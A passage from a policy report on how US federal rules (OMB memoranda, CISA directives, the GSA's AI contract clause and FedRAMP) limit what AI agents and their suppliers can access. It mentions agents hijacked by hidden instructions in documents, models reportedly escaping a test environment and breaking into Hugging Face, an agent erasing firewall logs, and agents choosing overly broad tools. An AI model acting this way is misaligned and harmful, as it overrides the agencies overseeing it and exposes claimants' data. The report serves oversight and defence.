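OMB has acted quickly on another subject. In July 2025 President Trump ordered that language models bought by the government should be truthful and ideologically neutral. Less than five months later, on 11 December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued as memorandum M-26-04, turned that order into contract requirements. It applied immediately to new solicitations for language models. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and give staff a way to report outputs that broke the principles. The memorandum also recommended that agencies add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend them.

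Agencies must request at least the supplier's acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, user guides, and a way to send feedback. For sensitive uses, they can request more, such as the standing instructions that shape the model's answers. They should also label the relevant terms as material to eligibility and payment, which helps an agency terminate the contract for default if the supplier refuses to correct a problem. A supplier that corrects the problem keeps its contract.

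M-26-04 concerns what a model writes, but OMB could use the same method to limit what an agent can access. A memorandum could require every supplier to list the tools its agent can call, let the agency switch off each one, and accept termination of its contract if it refuses. These terms would arguably be easier to enforce than neutrality, because an inspector can check a list of tools against an account's settings, whereas people will disagree about whether an answer is ideologically neutral.

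The method also has limits that would carry over to rules on what AI systems can access. Many agencies buy models through resellers, and Vought acknowledges that the information a reseller can supply depends on the developer's willingness to help. The requirements do not cover models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences. A deadline in a memorandum also does not guarantee quick results. Harper reported that Pentagon guidance on the same principles came in October 2026, seven months after the March deadline. M-26-04 itself expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its issue, unless the OMB director decides otherwise.

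### How easily a new administration can reverse them

The 2025 memoranda replaced two that the Biden administration issued in 2024, M-24-10 on using AI and M-24-18 on buying it. Early in his second term, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the Biden administration's AI policy. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, this did not undo what agencies had already done under the order, so a further order started a review of the remaining policies. In April 2025 OMB rescinded both 2024 memoranda, M-24-10 after about a year and M-24-18 after about six months.

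Much of M-24-10's content survived in its successor, including risk assessments, safeguards for high-impact systems and a process for waivers. In a 2026 analysis, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes the successor as similar in some respects but more flexible and more dependent on each agency's choices. The White House list of OMB memoranda up to 24 June 2026 contains no replacement for either 2025 document, and both still appeared to be in force in early December.

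The government's secure software rule, M-22-18, required agencies to get software producers to sign a statement that they followed secure development practices (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). On 23 January 2026, Vought (2026) withdrew M-22-18 and its companion, M-23-16, in a two-page memorandum, M-26-05, titled *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*.

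Vought objected that the old rule imposed "unproven and burdensome" paperwork, drew agencies away from requirements suited to their own risks, and ignored insecure hardware. The objection has some merit, because a producer's own statement proves little about its software. But M-26-05 did not replace the old rule with a stronger common check. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of software and hardware and develop their own policies for checking both. They may continue to use the old form, and they may require a supplier to list its software's components on request. A supplier may now face different demands from different agencies, or none.

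Suppliers know that the next OMB director could cancel a government-wide rule on agent permissions with a two-page memorandum, which gives them less reason to redesign their products around it. But a term in a signed contract binds the supplier until the contract ends or the parties change it, even if OMB has withdrawn the memorandum behind it. Some memoranda are also harder to abandon because Congress required them. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and agencies must publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. OMB can therefore rewrite that guidance much more easily than it can abandon it, though the Act would not require it to keep a rule on agents.

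### Binding operational directives

The Department of Homeland Security issues binding operational directives through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. These are compulsory instructions to federal agencies to protect government information and systems, according to text reposted in *Binding Operational Directives BOD 26-02* (TripleHelix, 2026). CISA says the directives do not apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems.

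Directives can set very precise requirements. BOD 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, requires agencies to rank security flaws by four factors: whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Agencies must fix the worst flaws within three days, and they have 180 days to meet the new deadlines, as Smith (2026) reported in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. The 180 days end on 7 December 2026. In some cases agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before the fix.

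BOD 26-04 does not cover the permissions of AI agents, and CISA does not appear to have issued any directive that does. CISA's recent work on AI has been advisory. In October 2026, CISA and the National Security Agency published guidance on keeping advanced models inside their test environments. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the guidance as voluntary.

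CISA could probably use its binding operational directives to cover AI agents, because it has already used them for more than patching. BOD 25-01 required agencies to identify their cloud accounts, install assessment tools and match their settings to CISA's standard configurations, according to a notice reposted in Cal Poly's *US CERT Current Activity*. A similar directive could require agencies to list every AI agent, give each one its own account, and remove administrator rights that no named official has approved.

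CISA would find it harder to prescribe the rest of an agent's permissions. A security flaw affects every agency that runs the software, so one deadline can apply to all of them. But whether an agent should be able to read tax returns depends on its task. A directive could set a minimum standard and require regular reviews, but someone in each agency would still have to go through the permissions one by one, as the invented benefits agency did.

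The directives do not bind contractors directly, but agencies can pass the requirements on to them. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* that CISA told agencies to review their contracts so that companies operating government systems can support compliance with BOD 26-04. AFCEA, an association for defence and security technology, reported that CISA also encourages state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure to follow the directive. CISA cannot compel them to do so.

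Compliance within the government is uncertain too. The 2021 directive on known flaws, BOD 22-01, required agencies to report their progress but did not penalize those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. In October 2026 a coalition urged CISA to issue a directive on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps. Starks (2026) reported in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that government auditors had found agencies had not taken security steps already required for this equipment.

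## The General Services Administration's contract clause for language models

The GSA has turned parts of OMB's purchasing policy into a standard contract clause for large language models, GSAR 552.239-7001. The number refers to the GSA's acquisition regulation, which supplements the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The clause limits what suppliers may do with government data, but does much less to limit an AI agent. The supplier must give the agency a record of the agent's steps, while the agency still has to decide which files and tools the agent can reach.

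### Three versions in 2026

On 6 March, the GSA released *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first widely debated draft of the clause. It applied to every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, the pre-negotiated contracts that agencies use to order common goods and services. Later that month, the GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

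The second draft appeared on 17 June in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, under the title *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The GSA took comments until 3 August. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that this draft applied only to contracts in which a language model would process government data. It also replaced a flat ban on foreign AI components with criteria for judging foreign control.

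The GSA issued the final text of the clause in memo RGO-2026-01, which it updated on 28 September. As Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the agency had received more than 75 comments over the summer and adopted some of them. It issued the clause as a class deviation, which changes the acquisition rules for a class of contracts before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, but contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage government contracts, could use it immediately and could also add it to existing contracts. It remains GSA policy until the agency rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

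The final clause names more kinds of product than the June draft did. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists chatbots, generative assistants, agentic systems, and document or productivity tools that use a language model. The clause applies only if the model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into it or comes out of it. An agency that buys an AI agent to process benefit claims would therefore use the clause.

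### Limits on the supplier's access

The strictest limits in all three versions are on vendor access. The March draft required vendors to keep human "eyes off" government data unless their staff strictly needed to review it to provide the system or respond to an incident. Vendors had to log and justify each instance of human access, keep it to the minimum the system needed to function, and let the government see the log.

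Suppose the benefits agent crashes while reading a claim. Under the March draft, the supplier's engineer could open that claim to find the fault, and the agency could see that the engineer had opened it and why. The draft prohibited the use of government data for marketing or business decisions, so the supplier's sales staff could not use the claim. The supplier also could not train a model on the claims, move them outside the agreed services without written consent, or mix them with other customers' data.

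The June draft replaced the general "eyes off" duty with specific technical controls. Letson and colleagues list encryption that makes data unreadable to staff, access controls that stop staff from viewing it, and audit logs that track processing without displaying it. The new requirement was stricter because it was meant to prevent staff access during normal operations instead of asking staff to justify it.

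The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of federal contractors, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that consultants often have to read a model's answers to do their work. The draft clause counted those answers as government data, so consultants could violate the clause by reading them. The association also asked whether the draft prohibited human review for safety or quality.

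The question about safety review matters for AI agents because the supplier's staff may be the first people able to recognize that an attacker has taken over an agent with hidden instructions. They can compare the pattern with attacks on other customers. Strict limits on the supplier's access make that harder, so the agency has to do more of the monitoring itself and may lack the staff to do so.

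The final clause allows companies that provide services such as cloud hosting, technical support, security and maintenance to have government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, Will reported. This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of least privilege, but it applies to the supplier's side of the system. The supplier will usually decide first what is necessary, and a contracting officer who disagrees needs logs showing who opened which records.

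Two other parts of the final clause extend the protection beyond the files an agency uploads. The first is a new term, "government usage context", which Wiley Rein says covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. For example, a sudden rise in questions about one company could reveal an investigation, even if no single question did. The definition resembles a test proposed by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University. Tillipman said in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, that the definition helped clarify the line between protecting sensitive information and making a product worse or driving suppliers away.

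According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the other part requires the supplier to delete government data and custom developments when the contract ends. This includes fine-tuned model weights, search indexes, caches and backups, and the supplier must document the deletion in writing. The contractors' association had asked for an exception for automated backups, because cloud companies keep these on fixed cycles and contractors cannot always have them deleted early. The GSA kept backups in the rule, although an agency can give other instructions in writing.

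### What the clause requires of an AI agent

The nine-page March draft does not require a supplier to list an agent's tools, give the agent its own account, or withhold permissions that its task does not need. The draft treats an agent's actions mainly as information. Its definition of "data outputs" includes any "output or action produced by the AI System", so if an agent deleted a file, the government would own the record of the deletion, but owning it would not prevent the deletion.

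Some provisions of the March draft could limit an agent indirectly:

- The supplier had to provide a means for the government to implement human oversight and intervention. An agency could use this to ask for an approval step before payments, but the draft did not require one.
- If the supplier had suitable tools, it had to let the agency configure controls that reject personal information before it enters the system. This would limit what the agent receives, although an agent that processes benefit claims needs much of that information.
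- The supplier had to protect government data from unauthorized access and disclosure. If an agent sent medical files to an attacker, the agency could argue that the supplier had failed in this duty. The supplier could reply that the agency had authorized the agent to read the files.

However, the draft also allowed the government to connect the AI system to its other systems as necessary for any lawful purpose, and it set no rule on how much access each connection should give.

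The June draft mentioned "tool calls" and "agent actions" only in its definition of "background data", which is content that belongs to the contractor. The definition, which the Coalition's comments quote in full, is meant to ensure that a contractor's own reference material still belongs to the contractor when an agent retrieves it. It does not affect which tools the agent may call.

The GSA's March draft required traceability. It called for a summary of an agent's intermediate steps and decision points, the reasons for sending a task to one model instead of another, and the sources the system had consulted, with links and excerpts. The agency had to be able to see these in the output and an audit trail.

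The final clause keeps a weaker form of this requirement. Zava reports that paragraph (f) requires a summary of recorded intermediate actions, the choice of model, the sources retrieved, and access by human reviewers. The agency must be able to retrieve the summary through a documented software interface. But the duty applies only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions, which limits what the agency can get from products that keep few records. If a required capability does not exist when the government awards the contract, the supplier may develop it on a best-effort basis and provide an interim solution. The clause also states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

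That caution is sensible, and for access control the record of actions matters more than the reasons. In the hypothetical benefits agency, a good audit trail would show a hijacked agent's change of address and the letter that followed, in order, with the claim number. Although the letter would already have gone out, the agency could then warn the claimant and remove the agent's permission to edit addresses. It would also have evidence for the periodic privilege review that AC-6(7) requires.

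The clause also gives agencies testing rights that they could use to examine agent permissions. The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choice. According to Zava, paragraph (j) lets the government test the system as configured for its own users and requires the supplier to make best efforts to provide the tools. An agency could repeat the experiment by Yang and colleagues on its own agent by offering it a narrow tool and a broad one and recording which it chose. A poor result would not oblige the supplier to remove the broad tool, but the agency could remove it or suspend the agent.

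This kind of test would be most useful when a supplier replaces the model behind an agent, because the new model may use the same permissions more freely. The final clause requires the supplier to make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the new model for at least 30 days before withdrawing the old one if the new model is a major version, or 15 days if it is a minor one.

An agency that wants to limit the agent's permissions has to do so in its own order or settings, for example by having the supplier deliver the agent with every tool switched off. The system's NIST baseline may separately require least privilege.

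### How the GSA enforces the clause

The clause takes precedence over conflicting commercial terms, including terms a user accepts by clicking a button. If a supplier's standard terms allow it to keep every prompt for a year and the clause does not, the supplier has to follow the clause. This matters because most AI companies sell to the government on terms they wrote for their other customers.

The main enforcement terms changed from one version to the next:

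| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor answers for every provider of the AI system | Contractor passes terms to four types of company, or obtains their attestations | Contractor passes terms to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Notice of a violation | Security incidents only, within 72 hours | Any known violation, within 72 hours | Material violations, within 72 hours |
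| Notice of weakened guardrails | Within seven days | Within seven days | Within seven days |
| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap left blank for the contracting officer | Up to 25% of the affected order |

The agency often has no contract with the company that built the model, so it relies on the main contractor to pass terms on to its subcontractors, a practice known as flow-down. Under the final clause, the contractor must do this for subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model if they handle government data. It must also use best efforts to vet them. According to Wiley Rein, the contractor can demonstrate compliance through flow-downs, written attestations from subcontractors, and records of its own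 checks.

Most of this evidence comes from companies with an interest in the result, and the clause does not set up an independent assessor. The agency can test the model's outputs, but this would not show whether an engineer at the hosting company read a claimant's medical file. To find that out, the agency has to rely on access logs or on the supplier reporting its own violation.

The seven-day notice covers changes that materially weaken a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increase its bias, or reduce its performance or truthfulness. If an update makes an agent less likely to ask before it deletes records, for example, the supplier must tell the agency what changed and why, how it evaluated the change, and what harm it found. As Zava points out, the seven days begin when the supplier identifies the change, so the agent may already have been running with weaker guardrails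 for some time.

A new tool might not trigger this notice, because it can expand the agent's permissions without weakening its guardrails. The June draft had a broader term requiring 30 days' notice of planned material changes to the service. A contracting officer could reasonably have argued that a new tool was such a change, but the draft's examples involved replaced models, new suppliers, and changes to data protection.

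Suspension is the quickest remedy. Under the final clause, the government can suspend use of the model at any time, without first showing a performance problem. This is useful in an emergency, but an agency that has moved its work to the agent may hesitate to suspend it unless the agency has staff who can take the work back.

If the government terminates the contract for cause, the contractor may also have to pay decommissioning costs, the actual costs of removing the system. The 25% cap limits this liability to $500,000 for an order worth $2 million. In both drafts, the liability arose only from breaches of the "unbiased AI principles", the rules on truthfulness and neutrality that M-26-04 turned into contract requirements. A contractor whose staff read claims without permission could still lose the contract, but the drafts did not add decommissioning costs for that breach.

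### Contractors' objections and the GSA's response

Contractors objected most strongly to being held responsible for models they do not control. The Coalition pointed out that most contractors are users or integrators, who build a product around somebody else's model. An integrator cannot guarantee that a model is neutral, stop the developer's staff from reviewing content, or compel the developer to reveal each intermediate step. According to the Coalition, the major developers sell on non-negotiable standard terms and do not sign separate attestations for each government contract.

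The association suggested letting contractors rely on documents developers already produce, such as SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and FedRAMP packages. It also proposed that the GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading model companies and publish a list of those that accepted.

The GSA also has a good argument. If the contractor is not responsible for the developer's conduct, and the agency has no contract with the developer, nobody may owe the agency a duty to keep the developer's staff away from its data. A contractor can also choose to build on a model whose developer accepts the terms, though this argument is weaker when every leading developer refuses. It would be better for the GSA to negotiate with developers directly than to use either version of flow-down, because the government has far more bargaining power than a small integrator.

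The GSA compromised with the contractors. The June draft assigned duties to four roles, and the final clause replaced those roles with one test of whether a subcontractor handles government data. The chipmaker Nvidia had argued for this approach over the summer, Will reported. The contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause, but now has to make "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. If the developer controls when a model is retired, the contractor has five business days to pass on the developer's notice and must make best efforts to provide access to the successor model. These terms are more realistic, but they give an agency less to enforce against a contractor that asked the developer for cooperation and did not get it.

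Developers of open models also pointed out that anyone can download their models, so they may have no contract with the companies that use them. The Professional Services Council, another contractors' group, called the flow-down duties unworkable for open-weight developers (PSC, 2026). The GSA responded by exempting contractors from passing down the rules on foreign ownership and control for fully open models, whose code and training data are public, and for open-source components. The exception does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds.

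The other main complaint was that the June draft was vague about when its requirements applied. The draft covered language models that "processed" government data, and the Coalition asked whether this included software that only cleaned the data beforehand. It warned that contracting officers would insert the clause as a precaution. The draft also excluded models that were "incidental" to a purchase without explaining how to decide which models qualified. It required notice within 72 hours of any known violation, however minor, which, read literally, would have made a contractor report even a routine disclosure filed a day late.

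The final clause applies when a language model is a "material feature" of the product, and requires notice only of "material" violations. These limits exclude trivial cases, but contractors may disagree about others. If an engineer opens a single claim without a good reason, one contractor may treat it as a material violation and another as a matter for staff training. An agency that wants notice of every such case should say so in its order.

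The GSA's largest concession was to exclude contractors' internal use of AI. Under the June draft, a consulting firm might have had to log each time an employee used a chatbot to draft or summarize something for a government project. The Coalition called this unworkable. The final clause exempts internal tools that the contractor neither delivers to the government nor lets it access, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

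This exemption spares contractors a great deal of paperwork, but it removes protection from some of the data the clause is meant to safeguard. A consultant hired to study fraud might load thousands of benefit claims into the firm's own AI agent, where they are as sensitive as they would be in an agent the agency bought. Other terms of the contract may still protect the claims, but this clause's rules on human access and agent records would not apply unless the contracting officer extended them.

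Reactions to the final text were mostly favourable but cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that it was a significant improvement and a stronger foundation for protecting government data. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, also saw many improvements but believed several areas could still discourage companies from selling to the government. The data company Palantir, which had urged the GSA to withdraw the rule, did not comment.

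### When a buyer demands fewer limits

A buyer's bargaining power can also remove restrictions on AI. The March draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It also prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The draft did not require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights, so the ban would mainly have affected restrictions outside the model, such as filters and usage rules.

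The June draft limited the licence to the purposes and work defined in the contract. Law firms disagreed about whether it kept the ban on refusals. Letson and colleagues listed the ban among the terms kept, but Jenner & Block wrote in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* that both the ban and the broad licence were gone. The firm had considered both among the most significant practical concerns for contractors that use commercial AI with built-in safety guardrails. Will's account of the final clause does not mention a ban on refusals.

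The March draft appeared during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the dispute reportedly began when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum to allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The administration then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

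The case for the government's position is that Congress, the courts and accountable officials should decide what the armed forces may do, and a private company should not be able to add its own prohibitions. The practical argument is that a commander needs to know a system will work when needed, and a supplier that can refuse lawful requests might refuse one in the middle of an operation. If suppliers set different rules, the same request might also succeed with one model and fail with another.

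The supplier's case is that a lawful use can still be unsafe with the technology available. The developer knows more than the buyer about where its model fails, and laws written before such models existed may not address what they make possible. A promise to allow every lawful use also commits the developer to uses that nobody has yet described, and gives up its right to object if the law later permits something the developer considers dangerous.

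An agency licensed to use an agent for any lawful purpose could still give it permission to access only one queue of claims. If the agency sets permissions badly, the supplier's restrictions can act as a second safeguard. For example, a supplier's filter that blocked the deletion of security logs would have stopped the update agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario from erasing the firewall logs. Under the March draft, the government could have objected to that filter as a discretionary policy.

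A supplier that declines a contract's terms normally loses only that contract. Anthropic lost far more by refusing, because the order covered every federal agency, including those that had no part in the dispute. Other suppliers now have to consider that risk when they decide which restrictions to defend.

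## FedRAMP certification of cloud AI services

The GSA's contract clause relies mostly on suppliers to report on themselves. FedRAMP, which the GSA also runs, requires an independent assessment for most kinds of certification. The assessor tests how the supplier of a cloud AI service controls its own staff, servers and software accounts, but usually not the permissions that an agency later gives to an AI agent.

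FedRAMP rewrote its procedures as the Consolidated Rules for 2026 and released them on 24 June. It had already replaced the term "FedRAMP authorization" with "FedRAMP certification" in May, and the Low, Moderate and High impact levels with lettered classes (FedRAMP, 2026). The new term helps distinguish FedRAMP's certification, which covers a service once for the whole government, from each agency's own authorization to operate.

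### Two routes and four classes

The older route to certification, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of NIST's SP 800-53. The cloud service provider documents how it meets each control on a fixed list. It normally also needs a sponsoring agency that has already authorized the service for its own use. According to FedRAMP (2025), approval in late 2024 took more than a year, and sometimes nearly two, and only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

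The newer route, 20x, needs no sponsor. The GSA announced it in March 2025, after OMB redefined the programme in memorandum M-24-15 the previous summer. 20x uses key security indicators instead of the control list. These indicators are short statements of results that the provider must achieve and keep proving, largely through automated tests.

| Class | Nearest earlier level | Least privilege under Rev5 | Least privilege under 20x | Automated tests of each 20x indicator |
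|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | Not mandatory | Not mandatory | Optional |
| B | Low | AC-6 is not on the list | Indicators apply | At least one recommended |
| C | Moderate | AC-6 and six enhancements | Indicators apply | At least two required |
| D | High | AC-6 and eight enhancements | Class not yet open | At least four required |

FedRAMP (2026) scheduled 20x applications to open on 3 August for Class A and 31 August for Classes B and C. It planned to pilot Class D in late 2026 and open it formally in early 2027. It also set up two temporary Rev5 routes that do not require a sponsor, one for services that had lost their sponsor and one for services that held the old "Ready" status.

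According to FedRAMP, the class letters show the depth of information in the provider's evidence, "not the 'security level'" of the product. A Class C service may be no safer than a Class B service, but its provider has to disclose more and prove it more often.

The class and route affect whether anyone checks least privilege. A provider can enter Class A with a recent SOC 2 Type II report and has to address only two identity indicators, on automated account management and passwordless login. Neither the Class A list nor the Rev5 list for Class B includes a least-privilege requirement. By contrast, the Rev5 list for Class D is stricter than NIST's own baselines because it includes AC-6(8), a limit on software privileges that those baselines omit.

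### From application to agency use

FedRAMP (2026) sets out most of the path for providers. For a Class C service on the 20x route, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The provider gets a listing on the FedRAMP Marketplace, the programme's public catalogue, and describes how agencies would use the service.
2. The provider decides which of its systems are in scope and writes a Security Decision Record, which explains how it meets the rules and indicators.
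3. An assessor that FedRAMP recognizes examines the service. The assessment must be less than three months old when the provider applies, although an assessor can refresh one that is up to nine months old.
4. The provider submits an evidence package containing an overview, the Security Decision Record, and a real or sample copy of the reports it will send to agencies. It must have checked the package within the previous seven days, and it cannot have the assessor apply on its behalf.
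5. FedRAMP reviews the package and, if satisfied, certifies the service.
6. An agency examines the evidence, configures the service, completes its own authorization to operate, and sends FedRAMP a copy of the letter.

The Consolidated Rules replace the term "third-party assessment organization" with "independent assessor" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). The provider still hires and pays the assessor. FedRAMP expects assessors to test the provider's explanations through their own research and technical review, assess every applicable rule, and report disagreements plainly.

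Certification depends on continuing checks. A Class C provider has to keep at least two automated tests running for each indicator and supply at least six months of results. A new service without six months of history can commit to meeting these requirements. An assessor returns every year, and agencies receive regular reports and can attend quarterly reviews.

As one of its continuing checks, FedRAMP sends test messages to providers' security inboxes, because its warnings about a 2025 emergency directive did not reach many providers. According to FedRAMP (2026), a provider must receive and deal with such messages promptly to keep its certification.

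FedRAMP may first publicly flag a provider that falls short. Since July 2026, its Marketplace has had a status called "FedRAMP Certified (In Remediation)" and shows when a service is under a corrective action plan. But FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, argued that companies unable to fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly should not be allowed to sell to agencies, as reported in SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). His remarks came after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

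The new rules also relax some duties for providers and agencies. Providers now have to report an incident only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal data. The potential for harm is no longer enough. If a provider found that one of its software accounts had far too much access but saw no sign of misuse, it might not have to report this as an incident. In the May draft, FedRAMP (2026) said agencies "must" review each of a provider's regular reports, but it changed this to "should" in the final rule.

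### Whether the identity indicators cover an AI agent

None of the 20x identity indicators mentions AI, so their effect on agents depends on ordinary words such as "user" and "account". Five indicators in FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026) matter most:

| Indicator | What it requires | Does it cover an agent's own account? |
|---|---|---|
| KSI-IAM-ELP, Ensuring Least Privilege | Each "user or device" can reach only the resources it needs | Unclear |
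| KSI-IAM-JIT, Authorizing Just-in-Time | Least-privileged, just-in-time authorization for user and non-user accounts and services | Yes |
| KSI-IAM-SNU, Securing Non-User Authentication | Secure login methods for non-user accounts and services | Yes, but only for how the agent proves its identity |
| KSI-IAM-AAM, Automating Account Management | Automated management of the lifecycle and privileges of all accounts | Yes |
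| KSI-IAM-SUS, Responding to Suspicious Activity | Disabling or securing privileged accounts after suspicious activity | Only if the account is privileged |

The least-privilege indicator, ELP, is the hardest to apply. It requires that "each user or device can only access the resources they need", but an AI agent is not a device, and most people would not call it a user. The best argument for including agents is that FedRAMP lists AC-6 as a related control, and AC-6 covers processes that act on behalf of users. The argument against is that the just-in-time indicator, JIT, expressly names non-user accounts, which suggests FedRAMP would have named them in ELP if it had meant to include them.

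An agent that works under an employee's account falls under ELP because the account belongs to a user. But the indicator limits the account to what the employee needs rather than what the agent's task requires.

JIT resolves most of the doubt for agents with their own accounts. It requires a "least-privileged, role and attribute-based, and just-in-time" model for "all user and non-user accounts and services". As written, this goes further than NIST's moderate baseline, which allows an agent's permissions to stay fixed between reviews. FedRAMP also lists AC-2(6), which covers changing privileges while a system runs, as a control related to JIT, and it added AC-6(8) to that list in October. A provider probably does not have to implement every related control, but the list gives an assessor grounds to ask about them.

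The JIT indicator does not specify how long a permission may last or how narrow a role must be. A provider could define one broad role called "AI agent", issue it for an hour at a time, and argue that it had met the indicator. The assessor would then have to challenge the breadth of the role.

SNU, on non-user authentication, would help an assessor object to an agent that logs in with an old shared password, but it does not cover what the agent can do after logging in. SUS, on suspicious activity, applies to privileged accounts. An agent that can read medical files but cannot administer the system may not count as privileged, even though an attacker who hijacked it could do serious harm.

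The 20x rules also state only that providers "should" apply all the indicators to everything in scope, not that they "must". On the Rev5 route, the access-control changes that FedRAMP proposed in March 2026 covered account types and the number of simultaneous sessions, but did not change AC-6 or mention AI agents.

### What the assessor examines

These indicators apply within the scope of the certification, which covers the provider's service but not everything a customer does with it. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), a provider must include all resources likely to handle federal customer data or affect its security. For an AI service, these would normally include the servers that run the model, the stores that hold prompts and files, and the accounts of the staff and software that maintain them. If the service depends on another company's product, the provider must explain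 how it uses that product and what it has done to reduce the risk.

The provider decides where the boundary lies. The assessment firm Schellman describes this as handing "scoping authority" to the provider. It adds that FedRAMP has removed most of the values it used to set for the blanks in NIST's controls. Providers now set and justify more of these values. This suits companies whose systems differ widely, but it gives the assessor fewer fixed values to test against.

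FedRAMP's scope excludes software that a provider delivers separately for an agency to install and run. Its examples include "agents", meaning small programs that run on a customer's machine, such as monitoring tools. The exclusion could also cover an AI agent that an employee installs on a laptop, depending on who manages it. The cloud model that the agent calls would still be in scope.

Agents that an agency builds itself raise the same problem. OpenAI (2026) suggests that agencies use its certified programming interface to add AI to case management tools and public services. If the benefits agency did this, its own developers would write the code that connects the model to claims, tax data and payments. FedRAMP's assessor would have examined OpenAI's side of the interface, perhaps months before that code existed.

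Applied to the invented benefits agency, with a few invented faults on the provider's side, the division looks like this:

| Fault | Would FedRAMP's assessor catch it? |
|---|---|
| A support engineer at the provider can open any customer's claims at any time | Probably, under ELP or JIT |
| The provider's file-indexing account can also delete security logs | Probably, under JIT |
| Two of the provider's internal services share a password that never changes | Probably, under SNU |
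| The product offers only all-or-nothing access to a connected system | Perhaps not, because the indicators mainly concern accounts inside the service |
| The agency gives the agent all 26 of a supervisor's permissions | No, because the agency sets them |
| The agent changes a claimant's address and sends a letter there | No, because each step uses a permission the agency gave |

The assessor would probably find the faults in vendor access and miss those in agent permissions. On the Rev5 route at Class B, even the first two faults might get through, because AC-6 is not on the list. A penetration test, in which testers attack the service as a hacker would, might show that the model follows instructions hidden in a doctor's letter, but only if the testers try that attack.

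An agency can catch what FedRAMP certification misses when it authorizes its own system. Before authorizing it, the agency must review the provider's secure configuration guide and set the relevant security settings. A good guide would explain how to switch off an AI agent's individual tools and who can switch them on again. If the system's baseline includes AC-6, the least-privilege control, the agency's assessor could then compare the agent's permissions with its task.

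OpenAI plans to add features to its certified service through FedRAMP's process for notifying customers of significant changes. An agency therefore has to read those notices to know when its AI agent gains a new tool.

### Whether an agency can demand stricter limits

FedRAMP (2026) includes a rule headed "No Additional Security Requirements" (AGU-AGC-NAR), which is based on the legal presumption that a certified service's assessment is adequate. By itself, the heading suggests that an agency cannot hold a certified AI provider to stricter requirements than FedRAMP's.

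The final text is much narrower than its heading, which FedRAMP kept from the May draft. The final text stops agencies from requiring "additional information or materials" beyond those FedRAMP requires. The draft would have stopped them from placing "additional security requirements" on a certified service.

The rule also has exceptions. The head of the agency, or an official with delegated authority, can require more after finding a "demonstrable need" and notifying FedRAMP, but the text does not require FedRAMP's approval. Agencies can ask general questions and seek clarification of the existing evidence without that finding.

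The effect on an agency that wants stricter limits for its AI agent depends on what it asks for:

- **Its own settings:** The rule does not stop the benefits agency from cutting its agent's permissions from 26 to nine, or from requiring a caseworker's approval for each payment. These are decisions about the agency's own system.
- **More evidence:** If the agency wants the provider to supply a full list of the agent's tools, or test results showing how often the model picks a broad tool over a narrow one, it may need a finding of demonstrable need. An agency that handles medical files should be able to justify one.
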